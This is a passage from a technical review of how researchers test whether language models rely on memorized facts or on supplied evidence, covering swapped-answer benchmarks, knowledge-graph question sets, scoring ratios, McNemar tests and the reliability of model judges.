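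Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, built the benchmark BRINK on this principle. They first ran AMIE3, a program that searches a graph for rules of the form

B₁ ∧ B₂ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ ⇒ H

If all the triples B₁ to Bₙ (the body) hold, then H (the head) is likely to hold too. For example, if Justin Bieber has the parent Jeremy Bieber, and Jeremy Bieber has the child Jaxon Bieber, then Justin and Jaxon are probably siblings. The confidence of a rule is

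confidence = (cases where the graph contains the body and the head) / (cases where the graph contains the body)

Zhou and colleagues kept rules that had a confidence of at least 0.3 and accounted for at least a tenth of the known facts of the kind they predict. For each rule, they took up to 30 cases where the graph contained both the body and the head. They deleted the head and made sure every triple in the body stayed. GPT-4 then wrote a question about the deleted fact.

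The tests used complete and incomplete versions of three knowledge graphs: Family, an artificial set of family relationships; FB15k-237, which comes from Freebase; and Wikidata5m, which comes from Wikidata. Systems answered the same questions with both versions of each graph. In the main tests, random numbers replaced the entities' names so that the systems couldn't recall answers.

#### Counting the answer that lost its triple

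Many of the questions have several correct answers, and a system can get credit for an answer whose triple is still in the graph. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report how often a system's response to a correctly answered question includes the "hard" answer, the one whose triple they deleted.

In their tests, Generate-on-Graph, a system designed for incomplete graphs, gave at least one correct answer to 60% of the Family questions with the complete graph and 58% with the incomplete one. But the share of those questions where it found the hard answer fell from 96% to 28%, or from about 58% to 16% of all questions. Generate-on-Graph fills gaps in the graph from the language model's memory, which doesn't help when every entity is a number.

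#### Trained and untrained systems

The six other systems also found the hard answer less often when its triple was missing. The loss was smaller for RoG and GNN-RAG, which Zhou and colleagues had trained on the benchmark's training questions, than for ToG and PoG, which explore the graph using a language model with no extra training. Under looser scoring, the share of questions with a correct answer fell from 69.5% to 63.0% for RoG and from 57.6% to 45.3% for PoG.

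Zhou and colleagues suggest that training helps a system generalize to indirect paths. However, they split the questions into training and test sets at random, so the same rules could produce questions in both. RoG may have learned which path usually replaces which missing relation, without getting better at inference in general. It did worse than PoG on symmetric relations, where the system only has to turn a triple around (if A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse). That should be the easiest kind of inference, so this suggests that RoG had partly learned specific patterns. The comparison also involves different language models, since RoG used Llama 2 7B and PoG used GPT-3.5.

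The systems scored considerably higher when given entities' real names instead of random numbers, while official Freebase codes barely helped. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems rely heavily on memorized knowledge. But as with the anonymized graphs described earlier, a name also helps a model recognize what kind of thing an entity is.

#### Do the remaining facts imply the answer?

In about 70% of the failures, the system didn't retrieve a path supporting the answer. In the other 30%, it retrieved one but still answered wrongly. BRINK therefore mostly tests whether a system retrieves indirect evidence, and secondarily whether it can reason from it.

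To check that the questions were answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave language models the relevant path along with the rule. GPT-4o answered 90–94% correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 84–88% correctly. This shows that the models can apply a rule when the prompt states it, but the systems in the main tests had to infer the connection.

Some of the rules are also doubtful. A confidence of 0.3 means that the graph contains the conclusion in only 30% of the cases where the rule predicts it. Some of the missing conclusions will be true, but others will be false. In one example from Family, person 139 is the father of 14 and person 205 is an uncle of 14, so the rule concludes that 205 is the brother of 139. But 205 could be the mother's brother. A careful model might decline to answer for this reason, and it would lose the point even though its reasoning was good.

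### Leaving one hop to memory

The model can't copy the answer in the Lisbon version that withholds the country, because the answer isn't in the prompt. The same is true of a question from Yamin and colleagues, which asks what language people would speak in Paris if Paris were in Spain. The premise changes the first hop, and the model has to supply "Spanish" from memory.

#### Small models trained from scratch

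Yamin and colleagues used an artificial graph in which every entity and relation is a single made-up token. They first trained a small model on all the individual links and some of the two-hop conclusions, until it could work out two-hop conclusions it had never seen. They then fine-tuned it on questions with a false premise. A third of the premises changed the first hop, a third changed the second hop, and a third were irrelevant.

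Early in training, the model did well with second-hop changes by copying the premise, but this success faded as training continued. It learned to use the premise but not to tell when the premise mattered, and it never did well with irrelevant premises, although they made up a third of its training.

The model's poor results don't seem to come from fine-tuning making it forget what it had learned before. In a control experiment, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write out the intermediate step of ordinary two-hop questions, and it reached 100% accuracy. When they mixed questions with false premises into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the kind of question where the model had done worst. So a small model can learn to use a premise selectively, but learning this later, from a narrow set of fine-tuning examples, is much harder.

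#### Cause and effect in GPT-4o and GPT-5

Yamin and colleagues tested larger models with yes/no questions about causes, where guessing gets 50%. The table shows how accuracy depended on the premise. The last column shows GPT-4o after they fine-tuned it on 160 examples with written reasoning.

| Premise | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with known facts | If excessive rain causes flooding, does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
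| Adds something new | If excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts known facts | If excessive rain makes deserts expand, does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
| Is irrelevant | If fatty food causes heart attacks, does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and almost perfect for GPT-5 | Higher than GPT-4o before fine-tuning |

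Yamin and colleagues interpret the third row as a failure to override stored knowledge. But "no" is also a defensible answer to the cactus question, because excessive rain can harm a cactus directly and the premise doesn't cancel that effect. The low accuracy shows that the models didn't reliably give the intended answer, but we can't tell from a yes or no whether they ignored the premise or weighed it against other facts. The Paris questions are clearer because a city in Spain can't also be in France.

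The small models used the premise even when it was irrelevant (context-overfitting), while the large models did worst when it contradicted what they had learned in training (context-ignoring). Yamin and colleagues suggest that this is because companies train their models to be factual. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) offers some support, since models trained to follow instructions rejected brief false statements far more often than versions without this training. But such training doesn't always have this effect, since the newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested had it too and nearly always repeated a false sentence.

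#### When evidence keeps a model from using its memory

Leaving a hop to memory only works if the model uses its memory. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a model answered 35.4% of a set of CWQ questions correctly with no facts in the prompt, but only 2.2–8.7% of them, depending on the wording, when the prompt included facts that didn't contain the answer. Cheng and colleagues found the same problem with their questions about invented organisms.

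Their two checks, asking for the stored fact alone and supplying both facts, would also help explain a failure on the Lisbon question.

#### Facts that should survive the change

A test for context-overfitting needs questions whose answers stay the same. Zellinger, Stephan and Roth (2024) designed a task, CFKGR, around this idea in *Counterfactual Reasoning with Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. They add a false triple to a Wikidata graph, such as one making Elvis Presley a citizen of Denmark. A model must then judge which other triples hold in this imaginary world.

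Some statements should become true, such as Presley speaking Danish. Others should stay true. Zellinger and colleagues divide these into near facts, which are directly connected to an entity in the false triple, and far facts, which come from elsewhere in the graph. They also include random false triples to catch a model that accepts everything.

If the premise is that Warsaw is in Chile, a near fact is that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and a far fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in France. A model that repeats the country in the premise would answer Chile when asked which country the tower is in. If a model ignores the premise, it would get both facts right but still place Curie's birthplace in Poland. The tester therefore needs questions about both kinds of fact.

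On a part of the test with answers checked by people, GPT-3.5 recognized 54.0% of the changes and scored an F1 of 62.3 on triples that should keep their status. The comparison included knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent entities and relations as lists of numbers. After adjustment to the false triple, the best embedding recognized only 34.6% of the changes but scored 97.2 on those that should not change. It had learned the original graph during training, which makes existing facts easy to retain.

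GPT-3.5 often seems to have misunderstood the task. In one case, the premise was that the boxer Joe Frazier had died in Moscow, and the question was whether the rapper E-40 would still be an actor. The model answered that this was unlikely because the prompt contained no information about E-40. It treated missing evidence as a reason to doubt a fact, which is a different error from applying the false premise too widely.

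BRINK's expected answers are more reliable for facts that stay true than for facts that change. Human annotators agreed with 99.7% of the expected answers for far facts and 95.6% for near facts, but with only 58.2% for the new facts meant to follow from the premise. AMIE3 produced the rules behind those new facts, which is another reason to be careful with BRINK.

### What training on swapped data teaches

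Training on altered evidence usually makes a model follow altered evidence more often, as Longpre and colleagues found in 2021. But the model might do this either by joining facts or by preferring any suitable name in the prompt.

Bi and colleagues used ConFiQA for training as well as testing. For each question, they wrote one response that follows the altered chain step by step and another that follows the true chain. They then trained models to favor the altered-chain response using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely than the other. After training, Qwen2-7B gave the altered answer 61.2% of the time on Multi-Hop Reasoning, up from 21.7%, and 54.9% of the time on Multi-Conflicts, up from 10.0%. The rate also rose from 54.8% to 92.5% on altered passages from Natural Questions, so the effect wasn't limited to ConFiQA.

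The preferred responses spell out every hop, which might teach the model to follow a chain. But the two responses in a pair differ mainly in whether their names come from the passages or from the real world, so the model could also satisfy the training by generally preferring names in the prompt. Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and scores changed by about 2 points at most. But those questions came without passages. To detect context-overfitting, the test would have to include a false passage and ask about something the passage doesn't affect.

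Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone had almost no effect, raising Qwen2-7B's score on Multi-Hop Reasoning from 21.7% to 21.9%. Bi and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't generalize well enough. But their test used the same kind of questions as the training, so the model may instead have learned very little.

Yamin and colleagues' fine-tuning also had mixed results. It helped GPT-4o most when the premise added something new and only slightly when the premise contradicted known facts. With irrelevant premises, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a drop that resembles the overfitting in the models trained from scratch.

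#### Larger sets of swapped passages

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) created the 99,094 swapped items in *Faithfulness-QA* mainly for training. They took questions with passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA and replaced each answer with a random entity of the same type. They haven't yet trained or tested a model on these items.

The replacement is automatic and doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations. It can also produce odd statements. When Amritsar replaces Chicago, one passage gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. Another example asks which island group uses the rufiyaa as its currency. The new answer is Sri Lanka, but the excerpt from the altered passage still gives the Maldives. This may be a misprint, but the quality check can't rule out similar errors in TriviaQA, the source of this example, because it covered only 200 items, all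 from SQuAD. If the dataset contains many such items, they would train a model to give answers that its evidence doesn't support.

A more basic limitation is that the questions need only one hop and the altered passage is always supposed to contain the answer, so a model can do well in training by copying a name of the right type, as in the Mark Dismore example. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* describes a method that deliberately encourages copying by training a model to prefer responses that reuse much of the passage. This may well reduce invented statements, but a better score on swapped questions afterwards would be weak evidence of better reasoning.

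Training data could discourage copying by including irrelevant passages and chains with a missing link, where the model should decline to answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that more examples with an answer led models to answer without enough evidence, while more examples without one led them to decline too often. When the two kinds of examples came from different datasets, models could learn to recognize the dataset instead of checking the evidence. It is therefore safer to make both versions from the same question and passages, changing only the fact that the answer depends on.

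## How should answers to swapped questions be scored?

The memorization ratio counts only answers that match the original or the substitute, so systems that behave very differently can get the same ratio. For example, these three imaginary systems get the same ratio on 100 swapped questions each.

| System | Original answer | Substitute answer | "Unknown" | Something else | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
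| A | 10 | 10 | 75 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 75 | 0.5 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

System A mostly declines to answer. System B mostly gives answers that match neither the evidence nor the real world, so it probably has trouble finding or reading the facts. The ratio describes most of the answers only for System C.

The ratio is also less precise for A and B than for C, because it rests on 20 answers instead of 90. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share s, measured on n independent questions, as √(s(1 − s)/n). For A and B, the standard error is 11 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 72%. For C, the standard error is 5 points and the interval runs from 40% to 60%.

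Counting abstentions separately can change whether a prompt appears to help. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models passages containing false answers to questions about news events. When the prompt told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check the passage and then rely mainly on it, the model stopped giving the false answer to 247 questions about events after its training. It declined to answer 243 of these and answered only four correctly, so counting only false answers would have made the prompt look like an improvement. With true passages, the same prompt turned 290 correct answers into abstentions.

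A method can also raise the share of substitute answers while making the system worse overall. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested CAD, a method that boosts words the evidence makes more likely and suppresses those the model would have produced without it. With Llama 2 7B, CAD raised exact match on swapped passages from 66.8% to 75.5%, but exact match over all test cases fell from 32.1% to 28.6%. These figures don't quite fit together, which makes them hard to use without knowing exactly which cases each one covers. The researchers say they asked each question both with and without the passage, so 75.5% on half of the cases would give at least 37.7% overall.

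### Splitting the results by what the model knew

A model that answers Chile to the Marie Curie question has set aside a stored fact only if it already knew the answer was Poland. In *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) call a question known if the model answers it correctly without evidence. They note that most earlier work didn't separate known from unknown questions. On an unknown question, the model might even have stored the substitute as the answer.

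Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, used a no-context probe to define two opposite errors as probabilities. Each depends on the model's unaided answer, the document, and the final answer that the model gives after reading it:

prior bias = P(final answer wrong | document right, unaided answer wrong)

context bias = P(final answer wrong | document wrong, unaided answer right)

The vertical bar means "given that". Prior bias is how often a model stays wrong when the document is right. Context bias is how often it gives up a right answer when the document is wrong. A test with only false documents measures only context bias, and a model could get a perfect score on it by ignoring every document.

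The test had nearly 1,300 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Wu and colleagues altered the answer in each document to varying degrees. They multiplied most numbers by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, shifted years by up to a century, and changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, an approach Dell'Oro later borrowed. The table shows what four models did when their own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column is the memorization ratio calculated from these shares.

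| Model | Kept its own answer | Followed the document | Neither | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 27% |

Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 had almost the same ratio, but Llama 3 was about twice as likely to give neither answer. When only the document was right, GPT-4o followed it 90.3% of the time and kept its own wrong answer 4.1% of the time.

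The headline figures in the paper are much lower. For GPT-4o, they are 30.4% for context bias and 2.1% for prior bias, half of 60.8% and 4.1%. The researchers seem to have divided by the combined number of both kinds of case, so these are not the conditional probabilities they defined. Their formulas also count every wrong answer, including those in the "neither" column. Counted that way, GPT-4o's context bias would be 67.3%. The same experiment can therefore yield a context bias of 30%, 61% or 67%, depending on the denominator and on what counts as an error.

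#### The size of the change and the model's confidence

Models followed the document less often the further its value was from the answer they gave without it. For a change of the same size, Claude 3 Opus followed the document about 30% less often than GPT-4o. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 without a document. It answered 30 or 45 when the document gave those values, but 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. A tester who uses only random substitutes, some of them absurd, will therefore get a different ratio from one who uses plausible ones.

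Confidence had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues measured it as the probability the model gave to the words of its own answer when it had no document. For every 10-point increase in that probability, the model's preference for the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

They also tried choosing between the two answers by confidence, comparing how high each answer's probability ranked among others of its kind. This cut the share of cases where GPT-4o followed a wrong document from about 61% to 21%, but raised the share where it kept its own wrong answer from 4% to 17%.

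#### Newer models

Lai and Huang repeated this kind of split with models released between late 2024 and late 2025. In the prompt, they warned the models that the passage might be wrong and told them to give the answer they believed. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer on questions about events before the end of its training data, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Model | All questions | Known | Not known |
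|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 63.2% (749) | 91.6% (1,076) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 70.0% (959) | 92.8% (866) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 74.1% (1,091) | 94.0% (734) |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 33.1% (1,422) | 76.4% (403) |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 21.9% (1,139) | 53.8% (686) |

GPT-5.1 and o4-mini gave up known answers much less often than GPT-4o did in 2024. However, the prompt could explain much of the difference, because the standard ClashEval prompt told models to use the document and included no warning. A similar warning had a very large effect in Jeripity Venkata's test.

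The split also changes the comparison between models. Over all questions, Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer 0.9 points more often than DeepSeek-V3. The gap was 6.8 points on known questions and 1.2 points on the others. The overall gap is smaller than either because Llama 4 Maverick had more known questions, and both models gave the false answer less often on those.

### What the no-context probe can miss

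Each model in the table has its own set of known questions, and GPT-5.1's is almost twice as large as DeepSeek-V3's. The extra questions are probably about less famous events, which GPT-5.1 may remember less firmly, so the two models' percentages in the "known" column come from different tasks. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them knew would remove this problem but leave mostly the best-known facts, so both comparisons are worth reporting.

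A single answer is also a noisy measure of knowledge. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a different kind of test, in which Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 of the same 18 in another. Its verdict was the same in both runs on only 11 items. If a probe behaved like this, over a third of the questions would switch between "known" and "unknown" on a second run.

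In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs would then agree on only two thirds of the questions, and the model would get a third of its correct answers from the first run wrong in the second. Lucky guesses end up in the "known" group and unlucky misses in the other, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

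Asking each question several times gives a graded measure of knowledge instead of a yes or no. In Miller's example, the variance of the average score falls by a third with two answers per question, by half with four, and by at most two thirds with any number. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, a model that would otherwise answer correctly 51% of the time gets the same score as one that would do so 99% of the time. Lai and Huang used a single answer at temperature 0 to keep the cost down, and acknowledge that using only one answer is a limitation.

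A right answer doesn't always come from a stored fact. When asked how long the Boko Haram insurgency had lasted by April 2026, o4-mini correctly answered 17 years, presumably by subtracting the starting date, even though its training data ended in 2024. The label "unknown" covers both a model that has no answer and a model that is confident in a wrong answer. The second case is still a knowledge conflict, so the tester should record the model's own answer as a further category.

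### Comparing answers item by item

Two overall percentages don't show how many individual answers changed. If a model gives the substitute answer on 40 of 100 questions under each of two prompts, it could be the same 40 both times or 40 different ones. A paired analysis takes the difference on each question before averaging. Let F be 1 if the model gives the substitute answer and 0 otherwise. The effect of a new prompt over N questions is the average of F(new) − F(old), which equals (b − c)/N, where b is the number of answers that changed to the substitute and c is the number that changed away from it.

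The same calculation can compare answers with and without the altered evidence, which subtracts the cases where the model would have given the substitute anyway. It can also compare two models on the same questions. Pairing usually makes the estimate more precise, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Under Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

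For yes/no outcomes under two conditions, the usual check is McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The formula uses only the items whose answers changed. A χ² value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely. On Lai and Huang's older events, replacing the warning prompt with the one that told models to check the passage and rely mainly on it changed 976 of o4-mini's 1,825 answers to the false one and 6 away from it. The difference is 53 percentage points, and χ² is about 956. For GPT-5.1 on events after its training, 36 answers changed to the false one and 49 away from it, so χ² is 1.7 and the change of prompt may have had no effect.

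When few items change, an exact calculation is better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, of which a new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. If each of the nine changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

Testing many models or prompts produces some false positives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models in pairs on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 differences were significant at the 5% level, but only three remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

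#### Questions that share a document

These calculations assume that the items are independent. If ten questions use the same altered passage and the model disregards that passage, all ten answers may be marked wrong for that one reason. The ten versions of each ClashEval dose question have the same problem, as do questions that share part of a knowledge graph.

Miller calculated the standard error in two ways for DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages. It was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as large, when they were grouped by passage. With the larger error, the test is about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions.

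Miller gives a formula for averages. For a ratio such as the memorization ratio, resampling whole documents is simpler. The tester randomly draws as many documents as the original set contains, allowing repeats, keeps all the questions for each document drawn, and recalculates the ratio. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Drawing single questions would make the interval too narrow. For a paired comparison, both answers to each question have to stay together in the draw.

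### Two copies that differ only in the inserted value

An ordinary swap compares a model's performance on original evidence, which matches its memory, and on altered evidence, which contradicts it. If the model does worse on the altered version, the conflict may be the cause, but so may anything else the edit changed. A stronger comparison uses two altered copies that are identical except for one value.

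*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs to test a system that stores documents in a model's weights. The two copies of a passage differ only in the fact that answers a question, which is a different invented name, number or date in each. The model is asked the same question about both copies. "Own" is the share of answers that match the copy the model received, "both" is the share of pairs where it answered correctly for both copies, and "leak" is the share of answers that give the other copy's value.

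| Qwen3-4B | Own | Both | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage in the prompt | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.2% |
| Without a passage | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Neither inserted value is in the model's memory, so recall can't produce the right answers. A lucky guess may match one copy but will rarely match both. Because the copies differ only in the inserted value, that difference must be what changes the answer from one value to the other.

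The "both" score also helps explain the failures. The figures imply that the model missed both copies in about 1% of pairs and exactly one copy in about 10%. Most misses must therefore depend on the value itself, since a passage or question that was too hard would usually have made the model miss both copies. Perhaps some invented names are harder to reproduce or to grade.

A model can pass this version of the test by copying the inserted value, but the tester can prevent this by placing that value one reasoning step before the answer. For a question about Marie Curie's country of birth, one passage could say she was born in Lisbon and the other that she was born in Osaka, with no country in either. A model that answers Portugal to one and Japan to the other has used the birthplace it was given and supplied the country from memory. The two values should be equally familiar and plausible,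 because otherwise the model may follow one more readily.

### Deciding which answer the model gave

All these measures depend on sorting answers correctly, and some sorting errors favour one source over the other. Exact match rejects "the UK" when the reference is "United Kingdom". Many question sets list several acceptable forms of the original answer, but a swapping program may record only one form of the substitute. A model that gives both answers equally often will then seem to prefer its memory. The tester needs equally complete lists of aliases for both answers.

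Accepting any response that contains the right name causes different errors. If the right answer is "Niger", the response "Nigeria" would be marked correct because it contains "Niger". The response "Warsaw is in Poland, not Chile" contains both the original and the substitute answer, so a program that looks for "Chile" first would record that the model followed the evidence. Responses that name both answers should have their own category.

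Another weakness of word-overlap scores such as F1 is that they depend on answer length. Zhong and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the passages for SQuAD, a standard reading test, and it got an F1 of 22.6. When they told it to output only the answer, F1 rose to 71.1, because it had mostly been losing points for writing full sentences.

A second language model can act as a judge and recognize answers that are worded differently. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a low-compute arrangement for search questions, in which exact match runs first and the judge checks only the misses. In a swap test, the judge would have to compare each miss with both the original and the substitute answer, because checking against only one would raise only that answer's share.

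#### Judges with memories of their own

A judge may also know the real answer, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that this can cause grading errors. They gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked whether the response was correct according to the reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of responses correctly with the real reference answers but only 49.8% after the researchers swapped them for random ones of the same type. A judge that rejected everything would get 50%, because half of the responses matched the reference. Errors were most common when the response matched the swapped reference, as it would if a model followed altered evidence.

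In a swap test, this error makes the tested model look more reliant on memory than it is. If a judge relies on its own memory and wrongly rejects half of system C's 45 substitute answers, C's memorization ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

Prompting helped only partly. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. A loss that large puts its accuracy well below 50%, so it must also have accepted real answers that the reference contradicted. Plausible substitutes lowered accuracy less than random ones. The choice of judge matters a lot, since GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets.

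It may also help to ask the judge which of two names a response means, without showing it the question, instead of asking whether the response is correct. Lai and Huang's judge did see the question, but it sorted responses into four groups: the original answer, the false answer, an abstention and something else. A second judge, GPT-5.1, reviewed 50 responses from each group. It agreed with the first judge on all 50 original answers, 49 abstentions, 45 false answers and 40 responses in the "something else" group. It labeled seven of the other ten in that group as the original answer and three as the false answer. No person checked either judge. For a system like B, whose responses are mostly labeled "something else", errors at that rate could change the memorization ratio considerably.

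## Does a lower score on swapped questions show that the model was recalling?

Researchers who swap the evidence often see accuracy fall and conclude that the model had been recalling the original answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which tests models on reworded exam questions, states the assumption behind this conclusion: "A purely reasoning-based model would show zero drop." Yun and colleagues also attribute the lower scores on CRiT-QA's rewritten passages to memorized facts.

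A short calculation shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model works out the answer from the original evidence with probability p and, when that fails, recalls it with probability m. Its accuracy is p + (1 − p)m. After the swap, the recalled answer is wrong, so the model is right only if it works out the new answer, with probability p′. The fall in accuracy is

(p − p′) + (1 − p)m

Only the second term comes from recalled answers. If p and p′ are both 80% and m is 50%, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The same drop occurs if the model never recalls an answer but reasons better about familiar names (90% correct) than about unfamiliar ones (80%). To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change nothing else in the questions and look at which wrong answers the model gives.

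### CofCA compares different questions

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) started from 300 Wikipedia passages. They had a language model replace names and other key words, then translated each passage into Chinese and back to change its wording. People checked the grammar and searched the internet to make sure the new content wasn't already there. A language model then wrote three new questions for each passage, one with two hops, one with three and one with four. For comparison, the researchers took 300 questions each from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue. The table shows exact-match scores for two models.

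| Questions | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.9 | 72.2 |
| 2Wiki | 59.7 | 68.7 |
| MuSiQue | 57.3 | 63.9 |
| CofCA, 2 hops | 53.1 | 59.4 |
| CofCA, 3 hops | 44.5 | 52.3 |
| CofCA, 4 hops | 42.3 | 50.7 |

In their ICLR 2025 summary, Wu and colleagues compare GPT-4's score of 69.9 on HotpotQA with its 53.1 on CofCA and conclude that models' high scores on existing question sets are inflated. But the two scores come from different questions about different passages, and Tighidet and colleagues point out that this alone could explain the whole gap. GPT-4's scores on the three Wikipedia-based sets already differ by up to 12.6 points, and none of those sets involves a swap. If we compare the two-hop CofCA questions with MuSiQue instead of HotpotQA, the gap shrinks from 16.8 points to 4.2.

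Wu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, using 300 rewritten HotpotQA passages and only two-hop questions. GPT-4's score fell from 71.35 to 65.62 after they replaced the key words, and to 63.49 after they also translated the passages back and forth. The total fall of 7.9 points is less than half the headline gap. More than a quarter of it came with the translation, which was meant to change the wording but not the facts, so even this smaller fall is not entirely due to the model being unable to rely on memory.

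CofCA also includes the sub-questions that make up each question. On the two-hop set, GPT-3.5 got the final answer and both sub-questions right in 13.3% of cases, and got the final answer right despite missing a sub-question in 17.7%. For GPT-4, the figures were 36.3% and 8.0%. Wu and colleagues count the cases with a missed sub-question as inflated performance. But these questions are about invented facts, so the model can't have remembered the final answers. It may have copied a name of the right type or slipped on a sub-question it could normally answer.

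One way to avoid CofCA's problem is to build both sets of questions from identical graphs. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes one such pair, SynthWorlds, which uses real entities in one set and fictional ones in the other.

### MemoReason keeps the questions the same

*MemoReason*, the 2026 benchmark from Tighidet and colleagues, applies the same idea to 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics such as the Apollo program. Each document has 12 questions, one for each combination of four question types and three answer types. The question types are extraction (finding a stated fact), arithmetic, temporal reasoning, and other kinds of inference. The answer types are answers that change with the swap, answers that stay the same, and answers that can't be determined from the document.

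For each of the 1,200 questions, the researchers made ten fictitious versions by replacing the names, numbers and dates they had marked in the document. The rest of the text, the question and the way to work out the answer stay the same. The new names are invented but pronounceable, and don't appear on Wikipedia or in a web search.

Rules keep each new document consistent. If the original reports 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, and numbers must stay close enough to the originals to avoid implausible values, such as a person living to 800. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the questions or answers.

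The prompt instructed nine models to use only the document. The table shows their accuracy over all questions. Its last column shows how much accuracy fell on reasoning questions (all types except extraction) whose answers change.

| Model | Original | Fictitious | Fall, reasoning with changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 7.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 8.0 |
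| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 6.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 7.8 |

Claude's overall score fell by 3.4 points, which raised its error rate by about 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%. The models also don't differ much in the last column, where every fall is statistically significant. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from February 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

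#### Which questions became harder

On questions whose answers change, accuracy fell by 7.4–15.7 points for inference, 2.6–15.6 for temporal reasoning and 1.4–7.2 for arithmetic. It also fell by 1.9–9.3 points for extraction, which requires almost no reasoning, so part of the difficulty is probably in finding or reproducing unfamiliar information.

When the answer stayed the same, changes in the models' scores on reasoning questions ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse. The fictitious documents were just as unfamiliar in these cases, so we would expect a larger fall if unfamiliar text were the whole problem. But these questions are different from the ones whose answers changed, and an answer that depends on none of the document's names or numbers may be easier to guess.

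On questions that the document couldn't answer, some models did better after the swap and others did worse.

#### Replacing only some of the entities

Tighidet and colleagues also tested seven models on documents where they replaced only some of the names, numbers and dates. Accuracy was lowest when they replaced 50–80% of them. For six of the models, accuracy rose by 0.4–0.9 points from there to full replacement. Claude's lowest score was 91.88%, at 80% replacement.

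The researchers suggest that a mixed document creates knowledge conflicts because it contains false statements about entities the model still recognizes. This would explain why models score slightly higher on a fully invented document, but the increases are too small to be strong evidence. Most of the drop in score remains even when the document is fully invented and little in it can conflict with what the model remembers.

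#### More reasoning did not close the gap

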